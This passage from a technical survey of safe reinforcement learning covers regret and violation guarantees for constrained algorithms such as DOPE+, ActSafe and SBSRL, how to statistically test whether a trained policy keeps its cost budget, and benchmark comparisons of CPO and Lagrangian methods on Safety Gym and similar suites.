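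The vehicle can learn in this way if it knows that the slow route has no cost and that no trip can cost more than 10. Even if every fast trip ended in an accident, using the fast route in 10% of runs would cost only 1 on average, so it can start with that share. If 40 of the first 100 fast trips end in accidents, the accident rate is below about 0.52 with 95% confidence. The expected cost of a fast trip is then at most about 5.2, and the vehicle can raise the share of fast trips to 19%. Because it is optimistic about reward, it takes the fast route as often as the current limit allows, and these trips provide the data it needs to raise the limit.

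The pace depends on the safe policy's margin. If the slow route had a certain cost of 0.9, the vehicle could start with fast trips in only 1.1% of runs, and would learn about the fast route roughly nine times more slowly. The regret bound reflects this by dividing by the margin $\xi$, the difference between the budget and the safe policy's expected cost. It is of order

$$\frac{H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}}{\xi}$$

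for $S$ states, $A$ actions and runs of $H$ steps, apart from logarithms and a term that does not grow with $K$ beyond logarithms.

A 2024 algorithm called DOPE+, from *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, reduces this regret bound to $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/\xi$, again with no violation. The improvement comes from a smaller safety margin for errors in the transition probabilities. Earlier methods allowed for an error at any step to change the future cost by as much as $H$. Changes that large cannot occur at every step of a run whose total cost is at most $H$, so DOPE+ uses a bound on their combined variance. If $\xi$ is proportional to $H$, the regret is within a factor of about $\sqrt S$ of the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee.

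The constants in these rates are large. The safety margin in DOPE+ includes a term of more than $10^4H^2S^2$ divided by the number of visits to a state and action. With ten states and ten steps, this term alone exceeds 1, the highest possible expected cost of a step, until the learner has visited that state and action more than 100 million times. An operator who used the theoretical margin would therefore run little but the original safe policy for a very long time.

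### A machine that never restarts

For a system that runs without resets, counting steps makes more sense than counting runs. In September 2026, Yu and colleagues gave the first computationally efficient algorithm whose regret and signed violation both grow like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps in a broad class of finite problems. In this class, the controller can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that the system eventually leaves for good. The algorithm requires the Slater margin, the reward function and the constraint functions to be known.

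The running total of violation, $z$, is part of the state, and the reward at each step becomes

$$\tilde r=r+\Phi(z)-\Phi(z'),$$

where $z'$ is the next total. The function $\Phi$ is zero while there is a surplus, curves upwards until the total reaches $\sqrt T$, and then rises in a straight line. Its slope acts as a penalty on violation, much like a Lagrange multiplier. Unlike a multiplier, it is a fixed function of the state, so the reward does not shift while the algorithm is learning. Such shifts had held earlier efficient Lagrangian methods for these problems to slower rates.

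The penalty becomes strong only when the total is comparable with $\sqrt T$, so the design allows some violation early on. In simulations of 32,000 steps, the algorithm had lower regret and violation than an earlier Lagrangian method. Its computation grows like $T^{5/2}$, so doubling $T$ multiplies the computation by nearly six.

The table leaves out logarithms, and the last three entries for regret show only the dependence on the number of runs or steps.

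| Method | Knowledge of safety | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Safe policy and its cost | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/\xi$ | None |
| DOPE+ | Safe policy and its cost | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/\xi$ | None |
| OptCMDP | The budget is feasible | $\sqrt K$ | Positive-part, $\sqrt K$ |
| Müller and colleagues | Size of the Slater margin | $K^{0.93}$ | Positive-part, $K^{0.93}$ |
| Yu and colleagues | Size of the Slater margin | $\sqrt T$ | Signed, $\sqrt T$ |

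### What continuity takes away

All these algorithms count how often each action in each state led to each result. A twelve-dimensional grid with ten cells per dimension has $10^{12}$ cells, and a controller that acts 20 times per second would need about 1,600 years to visit each of them once. The bound for DOPE+ has the number of states as a factor, so it guarantees an average regret below 1 only after more than $10^{24}$ runs.

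Counting treats every cell as unrelated to its neighbours. To learn faster, an algorithm has to assume some regularity, so that what happens in one state is evidence about others.

Linear models make the strongest assumption of this kind. Shi and colleagues use a linear mixture model, in which

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\theta_i\,\phi_i(s,a,s')$$

for known features $\phi_i$ and unknown weights $\theta_i$. For example, an engineer might have three simulators of a wheeled robot, for dry, wet and icy floors, and assume that the real floor behaves like a mixture of them. The learner then has to estimate three weights, however many states there are. The cost is also a linear function of the features, with weights of its own.

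Shi and colleagues' algorithm enforces a limit on every step. It uses the known costs of one safe way to complete a run and estimates the cost of every other transition by regression, adding a margin for uncertainty. It then works backwards from the end of the run and rules out each action that might lead to a state with no action certified as safe. This pessimism narrows the learner's choices, so the algorithm adds extra bonuses to the estimated reward to favour uncertain transitions and uncertain earlier and later parts of a run.

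With high probability the algorithm never breaks the limit, and its regret is of order $m^{1.5}H^3\sqrt K/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a parameter related to safety. A lower bound shows that some dependence on $\Delta$ is unavoidable. The regret bound does not include the number of states, but the whole guarantee depends on the features. For example, if the real floor has a patch of oil that none of the three simulators describes, no choice of weights is correct and the safety margin may be too small.

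### Gaussian processes and plausible models

A Gaussian process makes the weaker assumption that similar states and actions have similar results. A kernel function $k(z,z')$ measures how similar two state-action pairs $z$ and $z'$ are. The process uses the recorded transitions to compute a predicted next state $\mu_n(z)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(z)$, which is small near the data and large far from it.

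Suppose the standard deviation is 1 before any data, and the learner takes one measurement with a noise variance of 0.01. At a point whose correlation with the measured point is 0.9, the standard deviation falls to about 0.45. At a point with a correlation of 0.1, it stays at about 0.995. One measurement therefore informs the learner about nearby states but not distant ones.

To turn this into a guarantee, the theory assumes that the true dynamics $f^*$ belong to the function space that the kernel defines, with a norm of at most a known number $B$. A small $B$ rules out functions that vary too sharply. With high probability, every coordinate of $f^*$ then satisfies

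$$|f^*_j(z)-\mu_{n,j}(z)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(z)$$

for every $z$ and after every run, where $\beta_n$ grows slowly with the amount of data. The functions within these bands are the plausible models.

Optimism and pessimism now use different models from the same set. The learner may run a policy $\pi$ only if its expected cost is within the budget under the worst plausible model:

$$\max_{f}\,J_c(\pi,f)\le d .$$

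Among these policies, it can choose the one that would yield the most reward or information under the most optimistic plausible model. If the true dynamics are in the set, the first condition guarantees safety no matter how wrong the optimistic model is.

### ActSafe

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) argues that optimism about reward is not enough in a constrained problem, because a learner that seeks only reward may not try the policies whose data would show that better ones are safe. Its algorithm therefore first ignores the task and runs whichever safe policy passes through the most uncertain states and actions. It then pursues the task reward with the safe policies it has found.

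The analysis makes five assumptions:

- The dynamics and the cost function are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in state or action changes them by at most a fixed multiple of that change. The policies are also continuous.
- Independent Gaussian noise with the same variance disturbs every step.
- The learner starts with at least one policy within the budget.
- The dynamics belong to the kernel's function space and have a bounded norm.
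- The learner observes the state and knows the reward and cost functions.

Under these assumptions, As and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy used during learning keeps its expected cost within the budget. After a finite number of runs, the algorithm also finds a policy whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best in a reachable set. This set contains the policies the learner could certify by expanding a given number of times from the initial ones, so it may not contain the best safe policy overall.

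The expansion rule adds a policy to the safe set if it is close enough to one already there. The distance between two policies includes the term

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}T\,C_{\max}\min\Big\{\frac{L_f\,\|\pi'(s_t)-\pi(s_t)\|}{\sigma},\,1\Big\}\Big],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step, $L_f$ the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. With $T=100$, $C_{\max}=1$, $L_f=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, changing every action by 0.0001 adds 10 to the distance. A learner with 10 units of budget to spare could therefore change its actions by at most about 0.0001 in one expansion. Less noise makes the steps even smaller, because the proof relies on noise to blur the difference between two policies. The number of runs that the theorem requires is also proportional to at least $T^6$, so runs that are twice as long need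 at least 64 times as many repetitions.

As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is hard to implement in continuous spaces. In the practical version, they drop the distance rule and test each candidate policy directly against the plausible models. The theorem also applies to a final policy chosen for its reward under the worst plausible model, while the practical algorithm chooses its final policy for its reward under the best plausible model.

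The first ActSafe experiments stayed fairly close to the theory. Using a Gaussian process, ActSafe explored pendulum and cart-pole tasks for ten runs each and incurred no cost. The same method without pessimism did incur costs, as did an exploration method that ignored safety. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either because it was more cautious.

Other experiments used camera images and replaced the Gaussian process with a few neural networks trained on the same data. The disagreement among the networks served as $\sigma_n$. No theorem shows that the true dynamics lie among such networks or within their spread. Because an untrained network cannot be used to certify any policy, As and colleagues gave every method 200,000 warm-up steps in which violations carried no penalty. These steps made up under 5% of all the data, but they would be the most dangerous ones on a real robot.

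After the warm-up, ActSafe broke the limits in Safety Gym much less than CPO and two methods designed for images, and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. In harder tasks, where the robot received reward only near the goal, it earned far more than a version that maximized only reward, and exceeded the limit once in one task. The neural experiments therefore support the exploration strategy but do not test the theorem.

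### Safety across sampled models

Finding the worst plausible model for every candidate policy is usually intractable. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier algorithms, including ActSafe, approximate this search with heuristics and so lose their guarantees. Its algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ random models from the Gaussian process before learning begins and requires each policy to be safe under all of them. As data arrive, SBSRL clips every model to the current confidence bands.

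The guarantee rests on one of the sampled models being within a distance $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere. To allow for that distance, SBSRL tightens the budget:

$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\zeta\,\frac{\sqrt{n_x}\,T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma}\quad\text{for }m=1,\dots,M,$$

where $n_x$ is the number of state coordinates. Vignola and colleagues also replace ActSafe's separate exploration phase with a constraint. The policy maximises reward, but it must pass through at least a stated amount of uncertainty. If the best-looking policy is already informative enough, this constraint changes nothing. When no safe policy can satisfy it, learning stops, because the remaining uncertainty is then too small to matter.

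The assumptions resemble those of ActSafe. The noise is Gaussian, and the dynamics differ from a known prior model by a function of bounded norm. The prior must also be good enough that some policy stays below the budget by a margin $\Delta$ under every model the prior permits. The first theorem shows that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy used during learning keeps its expected cost within the budget. The second shows that, with the same probability and under some conditions on the kernel, learning stops after finitely many runs with a policy that is nearly optimal among those the learner can reach.

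A policy is reachable if the learner can turn it gradually into a known safe policy without losing the safety margin along the way. At the fork, the vehicle can steer left or right. If the learner knows only that the right-hand road is safe, it would have to pass through policies that steer into the ground between the roads to reach the left-hand one. The theorem then gives no guarantee about the left-hand road, even if that road is safe and much better.

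The weak point is the number of samples required. Suppose the state has twelve coordinates, a run has 100 steps, the cost of a step is at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the margin $\Delta$ is 5. Then $\zeta$ must be below about 0.000014, so one sampled model must be accurate everywhere, in all twelve coordinates at once, to within about a seven-thousandth of the noise's standard deviation. If a random draw had an independent 10% chance of being this accurate in each coordinate, two coordinates would need about 300 samples for 95% confidence, but twelve would need about 3 trillion. The real chance is far smaller than 10% for so small a $\zeta$. Sampling avoids the grid, but the number of samples the proof requires still grows exponentially with dimension.

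Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. With Gaussian processes, SBSRL met the constraint in every run on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks over five seeds and earned close to the best reward. A version that checked only the average prediction broke the constraint on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe with three or five runs of pure exploration.

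They then trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres to a goal, making 60 decisions per second. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. This version used neural networks instead of Gaussian processes and learned its initial policy from recorded drives of the real car. Over three seeds, it improved on that policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout, whereas a version that used the average of its cost critics incurred higher costs. Few of the other methods have been tested while learning on a real machine. But three seeds are too few to establish a low failure rate, and the theorems do not cover the neural networks that controlled the car.

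### Zero violation from the most recent motion

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, study a stricter requirement. The state must never leave a safe set, so there is no budget to spend, and the controller must manage this without first learning a model. Their system runs in continuous time without noise:

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u .$$

Here $u$ is the control, $f$ is the unknown drift, and $g$ describes how the control affects the system. A known function $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge.

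They first prove that no controller can guarantee safety from the current state alone, even if $g$ is known. At the edge of the set, the unknown drift could overpower whatever control is applied and push the state outwards. But a very short history is enough to solve this problem. The latest velocity, together with the latest control, shows the combined effect of drift and control. Since the drift cannot change instantly, the controller only has to correct that velocity.

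Suppose a vehicle is approaching a ditch at 0.3 metres per second and should instead move away at 0.1 or more, so its velocity must change by at least 0.4. Each unit of control adds between 0.5 and 2 metres per second, but the exact amount is unknown. Raising the control by 0.8 changes the velocity by between 0.4 and 1.6, which is enough in every case.

Ray and colleagues extend this rule to many dimensions. They prove that the state stays in a slightly smaller safe set if it starts there, and returns to it within a bounded time if it starts outside. The rule takes over only near the edge, so any learning algorithm can choose the actions elsewhere. In a simulated one-dimensional system, the rule kept the state safe from the start, while five adaptive methods had to gather data before they could. In a four-dimensional task based on vehicle turning, a simple policy-gradient algorithm with the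 rule never violated a constraint during training, while CPO sometimes did, and the two learned at a similar speed.

The theorem needs no safe starting policy, but the controller must know the directions in which the controls act, the sign of their effect and bounds on its size. The controls must also be able to push the state in every direction. This excludes a robot arm with seven motors and fourteen state coordinates. A motor's torque changes a joint's speed immediately but its angle only later, so no torque can instantly reverse the arm's motion when it reaches a forbidden angle.

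### Contacts and sensor noise

Contact with the ground or an object breaks the smoothness that all three continuous methods assume. A foot that just clears a step keeps swinging, while one that just catches it stops, so two almost identical states can have very different successors. A function with such a jump does not belong to the space of a continuous kernel for any bound $B$. The Gaussian process will smooth over the jump and may assign low uncertainty to wrong predictions near it. For the method of Ray and colleagues, the velocity just before an impact gives no information about the velocity just after it.

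An engineer can model contact as a stiff spring, which makes the dynamics continuous but requires large constants. In the sample bound for SBSRL, raising $B$ from 1 to 2 with twelve coordinates multiplies the number of samples by about 66 million. Costs can jump as well. The theorem of As and colleagues requires Lipschitz continuous costs, which rules out a cost that switches from 0 to 1 on contact, yet they illustrate their setting with a cost of 1 for each collision. The main analysis of SBSRL needs only bounded costs.

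Sensor noise is a different problem, because these theorems assume that the Gaussian noise disturbs the robot's motion and that the learner observes the resulting state exactly. If the learner gets a noisy reading instead, the inputs to the regression are wrong as well as the outputs, and the confidence bands may be too narrow. Delays have a similar effect, because the latest reading no longer determines what happens next. Vignola and colleagues reduced this problem by giving their race car the last five measurements, but their proof assumes a fully observed state.

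Noise is worst for a method that relies on the latest velocity. If each position reading has an error of about 1 millimetre, a velocity calculated from two readings 0.01 seconds apart has an error of about 0.14 metres per second. With readings 0.001 seconds apart, the error is about 1.4 metres per second, more than four times the speed of the vehicle approaching the ditch. The proof needs ever shorter intervals, which make this error larger. Ray and colleagues leave both noise and discrete time steps to future work.

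## Testing whether a trained policy keeps its budget

Theorems on safe learning rarely cover the neural network policies that control real robots. To find out whether such a policy stays within its budget, an operator usually has to run it many times and measure its constraint violations.

### What a finite test can establish

Suppose an operator runs a finished policy $n$ times and observes a mean cost of $\hat C$. If the runs are independent and the cost of each run lies between 0 and $B$, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives an upper limit on the true expected cost:

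$$\mathbb{E}[C]\ \le\ \hat C+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

The limit holds with confidence $1-\alpha$. In the two-route example, the cost of a run is at most 10, so with 1,000 runs and 95% confidence the second term is about 0.39. The operator can certify a budget of 1 only if the observed mean is at most 0.61, or 61 accidents in the 1,000 runs.

The vehicle that drives fast in 25% of its runs has an expected cost of exactly 1, so it keeps its budget, but it would have about 100 accidents in the test and almost certainly fail. For a 90% chance of passing, it could take the fast route in only about 13% of its runs, which lowers the expected reward from 5.5 to about 4.8. A longer test reduces this loss slowly, since shrinking the margin from 0.39 to 0.1 takes about 15,000 runs.

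Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound because it holds for any distribution of costs between 0 and 10. If the operator knows that every run costs either 0 or 10, they can use an exact binomial calculation to certify the budget with up to about 84 accidents in 1,000 runs.

Even if 300 runs show no violation, the violation rate may still be about 1%, since a policy with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing them all without one. For the vehicle, a rate of at most 1% means an expected cost of at most 0.1. No number of runs can confirm an almost-sure constraint. A policy that violates its limit once in a million runs will pass a test of 300 runs 99.97% of the time.

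Tests need many more runs when the largest possible cost is far above the budget. A common benchmark setting assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step, with runs of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, so the cost of a run can reach 1,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, the operator would need about 2,400 runs to certify the limit even if every run had zero cost, and about 60,000 if the observed mean were 20. Bounds that also use the observed spread of costs need fewer runs when the costs vary little, but published tests are usually still far too small. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of planning and scheduling tasks, reports averages over ten runs, and Brahmanage and Kumar used 20 runs for each combination of task, budget and seed.

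These calculations also assume that the operator chose the policy before the test. If 20 policies are over budget and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by separating selection from testing. It trained each method with ten seeds, used short tests of ten runs to pick one version of the policy per seed, and tested each chosen policy on 1,000 runs.

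### When test conditions differ from use

A certificate applies only to the conditions of the test. If the true chance of an accident on the fast route is 0.4 but the simulator uses 0.1, a vehicle that takes this route half the time has an expected cost of 0.5 in the simulator and 2 on the road. It would usually pass the test anyway, and more simulated runs would make the operator more confident in the estimate of 0.5 without correcting it.

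The operator can allow for a difference between the simulator and actual use by making the test stricter. If at most 3% of runs would turn out differently in use, and each of these could add at most 10 to the cost, the expected cost can rise by at most 0.3. The observed mean in the 1,000-run test must then be at most 0.31 instead of 0.61. The 3% is hard to justify, because simulator runs alone cannot show how often the simulator is wrong.

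Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested two leading algorithms of 2020 on simulated tasks that combined several real-world difficulties, such as delays and noise. Performance fell quickly even when these difficulties were mild. The algorithms had trained under the same difficulties, so a policy that faced them only after training would probably have done no better.

The policy itself can also differ between test and use. Many algorithms add random noise to actions during training and remove it for the final test. If the vehicle always took its most likely route, a policy with a 25% fast share would always drive slowly, and one with a 60% fast share would always drive fast. An operator should therefore test the version that will control the machine, including any safety layer.

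### The main test suites

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) made it possible to compare constrained algorithms on a common set of continuous control tasks. A simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. It must avoid dangerous areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects, and pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe. The robot is a point, a two-wheeled car or the four-legged Doggo. Three robots, three kinds of task and two levels of difficulty make 18 constrained tasks. Another nine tasks have no hazards and are used to check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all.

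The cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. The suite does not set a limit on the total. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei chose a limit of 25 per run of 1,000 steps, and many later papers use the same number. The layout changes at random in every run, so a policy cannot memorise a safe path, but training and test layouts come from the same distribution unless the user separates them.

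Three later suites add robots and tasks:

- **Bullet-Safety-Gym.** Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, combined four robots, including a drone, with four tasks on a free physics simulator. The limits suit the tasks better than a single number would. They are 0.2 for collecting apples among bombs, 10 for most tasks with obstacles, and 25 elsewhere.
- **Safety-Gymnasium.** This successor to Safety Gym adds speed limits for walking robots, camera images, several robots acting together, and a pair of robotic hands that throw and catch a ball. In one of the hand tasks, each step with a finger joint outside a range of 20 degrees has a cost of 1.
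- **GUARD.** This suite includes robot arms and drones, and hazards that chase the robot. Its 72 predefined tests have a target cost of zero.

DSRL, the suite for offline methods, covers tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and a driving simulator. A policy counts as safe if its mean cost is at most the limit, meaning a normalised cost of at most 1. The limits vary between papers. Brahmanage and Kumar averaged over three budgets per task, whereas *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) used a limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the rest. Its method uses information about the safety of individual states, but the paper notes that the standard test measures only the average cost of a run.

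### Constrained policy optimisation against Lagrangian methods

In the first tests of constrained policy optimisation (CPO), CPO kept closer to its limit than a primal-dual method did. The best-known result from Safety Gym contradicted this. Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained five algorithms on all 18 Safety Gym tasks, with three seeds each. The table shows averages relative to an unconstrained PPO controller. Excess cost is how far a run's mean cost exceeds the limit at the end of training, and the cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training.

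| Method | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, unconstrained | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO's return was two to three times that of the Lagrangian methods, but its excess cost was more than 20 times theirs. Ray, Achiam and Amodei attribute this to approximation errors in CPO and infer that their tasks were harder than those first used to test it. They also left out the learned safety margin that had almost entirely compensated for such errors in 2017, so they did not test the complete original method.

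On the Doggo tasks, which use the hardest robot, the Lagrangian methods had a low constraint cost because they had hardly learned to do the task. Their average returns were 0% and 5% of unconstrained PPO's. CPO's average return was 55% of unconstrained PPO's, but it exceeded the cost limit by more than unconstrained PPO did.

CPO did better in Gronauer's tests, meeting the limit on 13 of the 16 tasks, as many as TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The Lagrangian method did better overall, beating CPO and two other constrained methods on ten tasks, mainly because it earned more reward. Gronauer attributes CPO's lower cost to exploration noise that faded to zero during training, whereas constant noise had pushed it over the limit in Safety Gym. He also tried nine combinations of settings for each constrained method and reported the best one, which tends to inflate the scores somewhat.

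*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight constrained algorithms for single robots, using a cost limit of 25. The first two columns of numbers below are averages of its published scores for 20 navigation tasks. Reward is relative to unconstrained PPO, and cost is relative to the limit.

| Method | Mean reward, navigation | Mean cost, navigation | Navigation tasks within limit | Speed-limit tasks within limit |
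|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.36 | 0.84 | 14 of 20 | 5 of 6 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 0.30 | 1.20 | 9 of 20 | 6 of 6 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.64 | 1.23 | 8 of 20 | 4 of 6 |
| CPO | 0.67 | 1.32 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 6 |
| FOCOPS | 0.35 | 1.66 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 6 |

The large gap between CPO and TRPO with a multiplier has almost disappeared here, with the two having similar rewards and costs and each exceeding the limit on 12 navigation tasks. Both Lagrangian methods stayed close to the limit in Safety Gym, but here the choice between PPO and TRPO matters more than the choice between a multiplier and CPO.

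Ji and colleagues also report that CPO's cost fluctuated less during training than that of PPO with a multiplier, and that adding a PID controller reduced the fluctuations. The PID version finished over the limit on 11 navigation tasks, compared with six for the ordinary multiplier, so steadier training did not produce more policies within the limit. They write that all the safe algorithms met the limit on the speed-limit tasks, but their table contains exceptions, including TRPO with a multiplier, whose cost on the humanoid was 2.38 times the limit.

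The results in *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) come closer to the original finding. Zhao and colleagues built every method on TRPO so that only the safety component differed. In the four tests they chose to compare types of method, Lagrangian methods had the lowest costs, followed by CPO and its relatives. CPO kept its reward close to that of unconstrained TRPO, but had trouble learning safe behaviour on more complex robots. Methods that correct single actions with a safety layer were the least safe in these tests, although Zhao and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that these methods reduce cost better than the others. The paper therefore doesn't give an exact ranking of the three groups. Its firmest result is that CPO and the Lagrangian methods rarely reached zero violations, even with a target of zero.

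*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark built on a fast simulator, trained its baselines with 20 seeds on eight tasks and also varied their settings. PPO with an ordinary or PID Lagrange multiplier and FOCOPS stayed close to the cost limit under most settings. Reward depended much more on settings unrelated to safety. In one task, where a point robot pushes a box, reducing the size of PPO's policy updates raised the reward of both Lagrangian methods and a third PPO-based method from between 25 and 34 to about 81. This change alone put them ahead of FOCOPS, which had previously done better.

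*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its two new methods against CPO, C-TRPO and two off-policy methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. It compared reward only among methods that met the limit of 25. One of the new methods, VT-MPO, had the best overall balance between return and violation. This is weaker evidence than an independent comparison, because the inventors of a method know best how to tune it. The paper also reports that, with a fixed penalty weight, a version of the other new method either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward on a task where a car presses buttons.

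CPO often earned more reward than Lagrangian methods and violated the constraints more. But noise, the underlying algorithm and a few general settings can shrink or reverse the difference, so the evidence does not support a fixed ranking of the two.

### What the mean cost leaves out

Most papers report the mean cost over several seeds and test runs. This mean can be within the budget even when the single policy an operator deploys is not. Suppose a designer trains the vehicle's policy five times, and four of the resulting policies always drive slowly while the fifth always drives fast. The mean expected cost is 0.8, within the budget of 1, but the fifth policy has an expected cost of 4. The designer should test the chosen policy on its own, and again after any retraining.

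Averaging over tasks or budgets causes the same problem. In the Safety-Gymnasium results, PPO with a multiplier has a mean cost of 0.84 times the limit but exceeds the limit on six of the 20 tasks. Suppose an offline policy ignores its budget and has a cost of 15 whether the limit is 10, 20 or 40. Its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average about 0.88, so the policy appears safe even though it exceeds the tightest limit by 50%.

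The mean also gives little information about single runs, which an operator needs if the limit applies to every run. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports more useful figures: the share of runs in which every state met every constraint, the largest violation in 10,000 runs, and the safety rate of the worst of the ten trained policies. Wagner and colleagues report a safety probability alongside reward and cost, and mark every method whose safety probability is below 50%.

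A policy can score well at the end of training even if the training itself was dangerous. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the return and cost of the final policy. Safety Gym's cost rate, which is the average cost per step over training, fills part of this gap. If the limit is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of at most 0.025 means that training episodes met the limit on average. Ray, Achiam and Amodei count all costs instead of only the excess over the limit, because every unit of cost is harm done. But they acknowledge that a training run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one. This happens with the vehicle trained with the simple Lagrangian update, whose swings average out to the budget.

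Gronauer deliberately leaves violations during training out of his measure, because he is interested in policies that learn in a simulator and then move to a real robot. He still observed that every method violated the constraints at some point during training, and he suggests that this type of algorithm may be unsuitable for learning on a real robot.

### How far to trust a published score

Experiments commonly use three to five seeds, which can be too few to rank methods. In *CRAX*, the 95% confidence interval for the final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Even with 20 seeds, it was about ±30% on the hardest tasks, because training sometimes failed completely. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did because the first few results happened to be similar, so a small error bar from three seeds may be luck.

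*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeated its tests with six seeds instead of three and reports that the results were stable. For a drone flying in a circle, however, the mean normalised cost fell from 0.23 to 0.02. Costs cannot be negative, so adding three seeds to the original three could at most have halved the mean. At least some of the original seeds must therefore have had lower costs in the six-seed calculation. Both means are far below the limit of 1, so the policy counts as safe either way, but a similar change near the limit could change whether a policy counts as safe.

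An algorithm's measured cost and reward also depend on its implementation. Ji and colleagues compared their implementations of four algorithms with other published ones. For TRPO with a multiplier on the humanoid, the cost was 0.01, 0.79 or 2.38 times the limit, depending on the implementation. The one with the lowest cost earned only 5% of the reward of unconstrained PPO, while the others earned about 70%. On a task where a car presses buttons, the cost of FOCOPS was 1.21 times the limit in their implementation and 6.02 times in the original. If a paper takes its baseline from one code library, the differences it reports may therefore be due to the code as much as to the algorithms.

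The evidence on tuning is mixed. Gronauer found that no single choice of settings kept cost within the limit on all his tasks, and that constraints made deep reinforcement learning even more sensitive to its settings than usual. In *CRAX*, by contrast, cost was much less sensitive to settings than reward was for three of the methods. The two studies used different tasks and largely different algorithms, so the newer result does not show that designers can skip tuning. Published scores normally leave out the violations from settings that researchers tried and rejected.

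A policy that clearly meets its limit may still be needlessly cautious. Most benchmark suites cannot measure this because nobody knows the best possible reward. Some tasks in *SafeOR-Gym* contain no randomness, so a conventional optimisation program can calculate the best plan that satisfies every constraint. Evaluators can then compare the learned policy's reward with a true optimum instead of with an unconstrained controller's reward.

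### Testing on physical machines

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that results in their simulator may not carry over to complex real applications, and they leave tests on physical robots to future work. Vignola and colleagues' race car stayed within a stated limit while learning, but that test was too small to establish a low failure rate, and so was Chow and colleagues' test of a robot making trips in an office.

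Time is one obstacle, since a test of 1,000 runs takes 50 hours if each run lasts two minutes and the robot needs another minute to return to its starting position. Batteries drain and joints wear during such a test, so later runs may have a different cost distribution from earlier ones. The operator would have to check for a trend before treating the runs as equivalent.

Harm during the test is a bigger obstacle when the budget covers accidents. The two-route vehicle can pass its 1,000-run test with up to 61 accidents, which no operator would accept on a real road. A simulator can supply most of the runs, but the operator then needs separate evidence that the simulated accident rate is right. When the budget covers energy use or ordinary wear, the machine can gather the test data on the job, because normal work involves both anyway.
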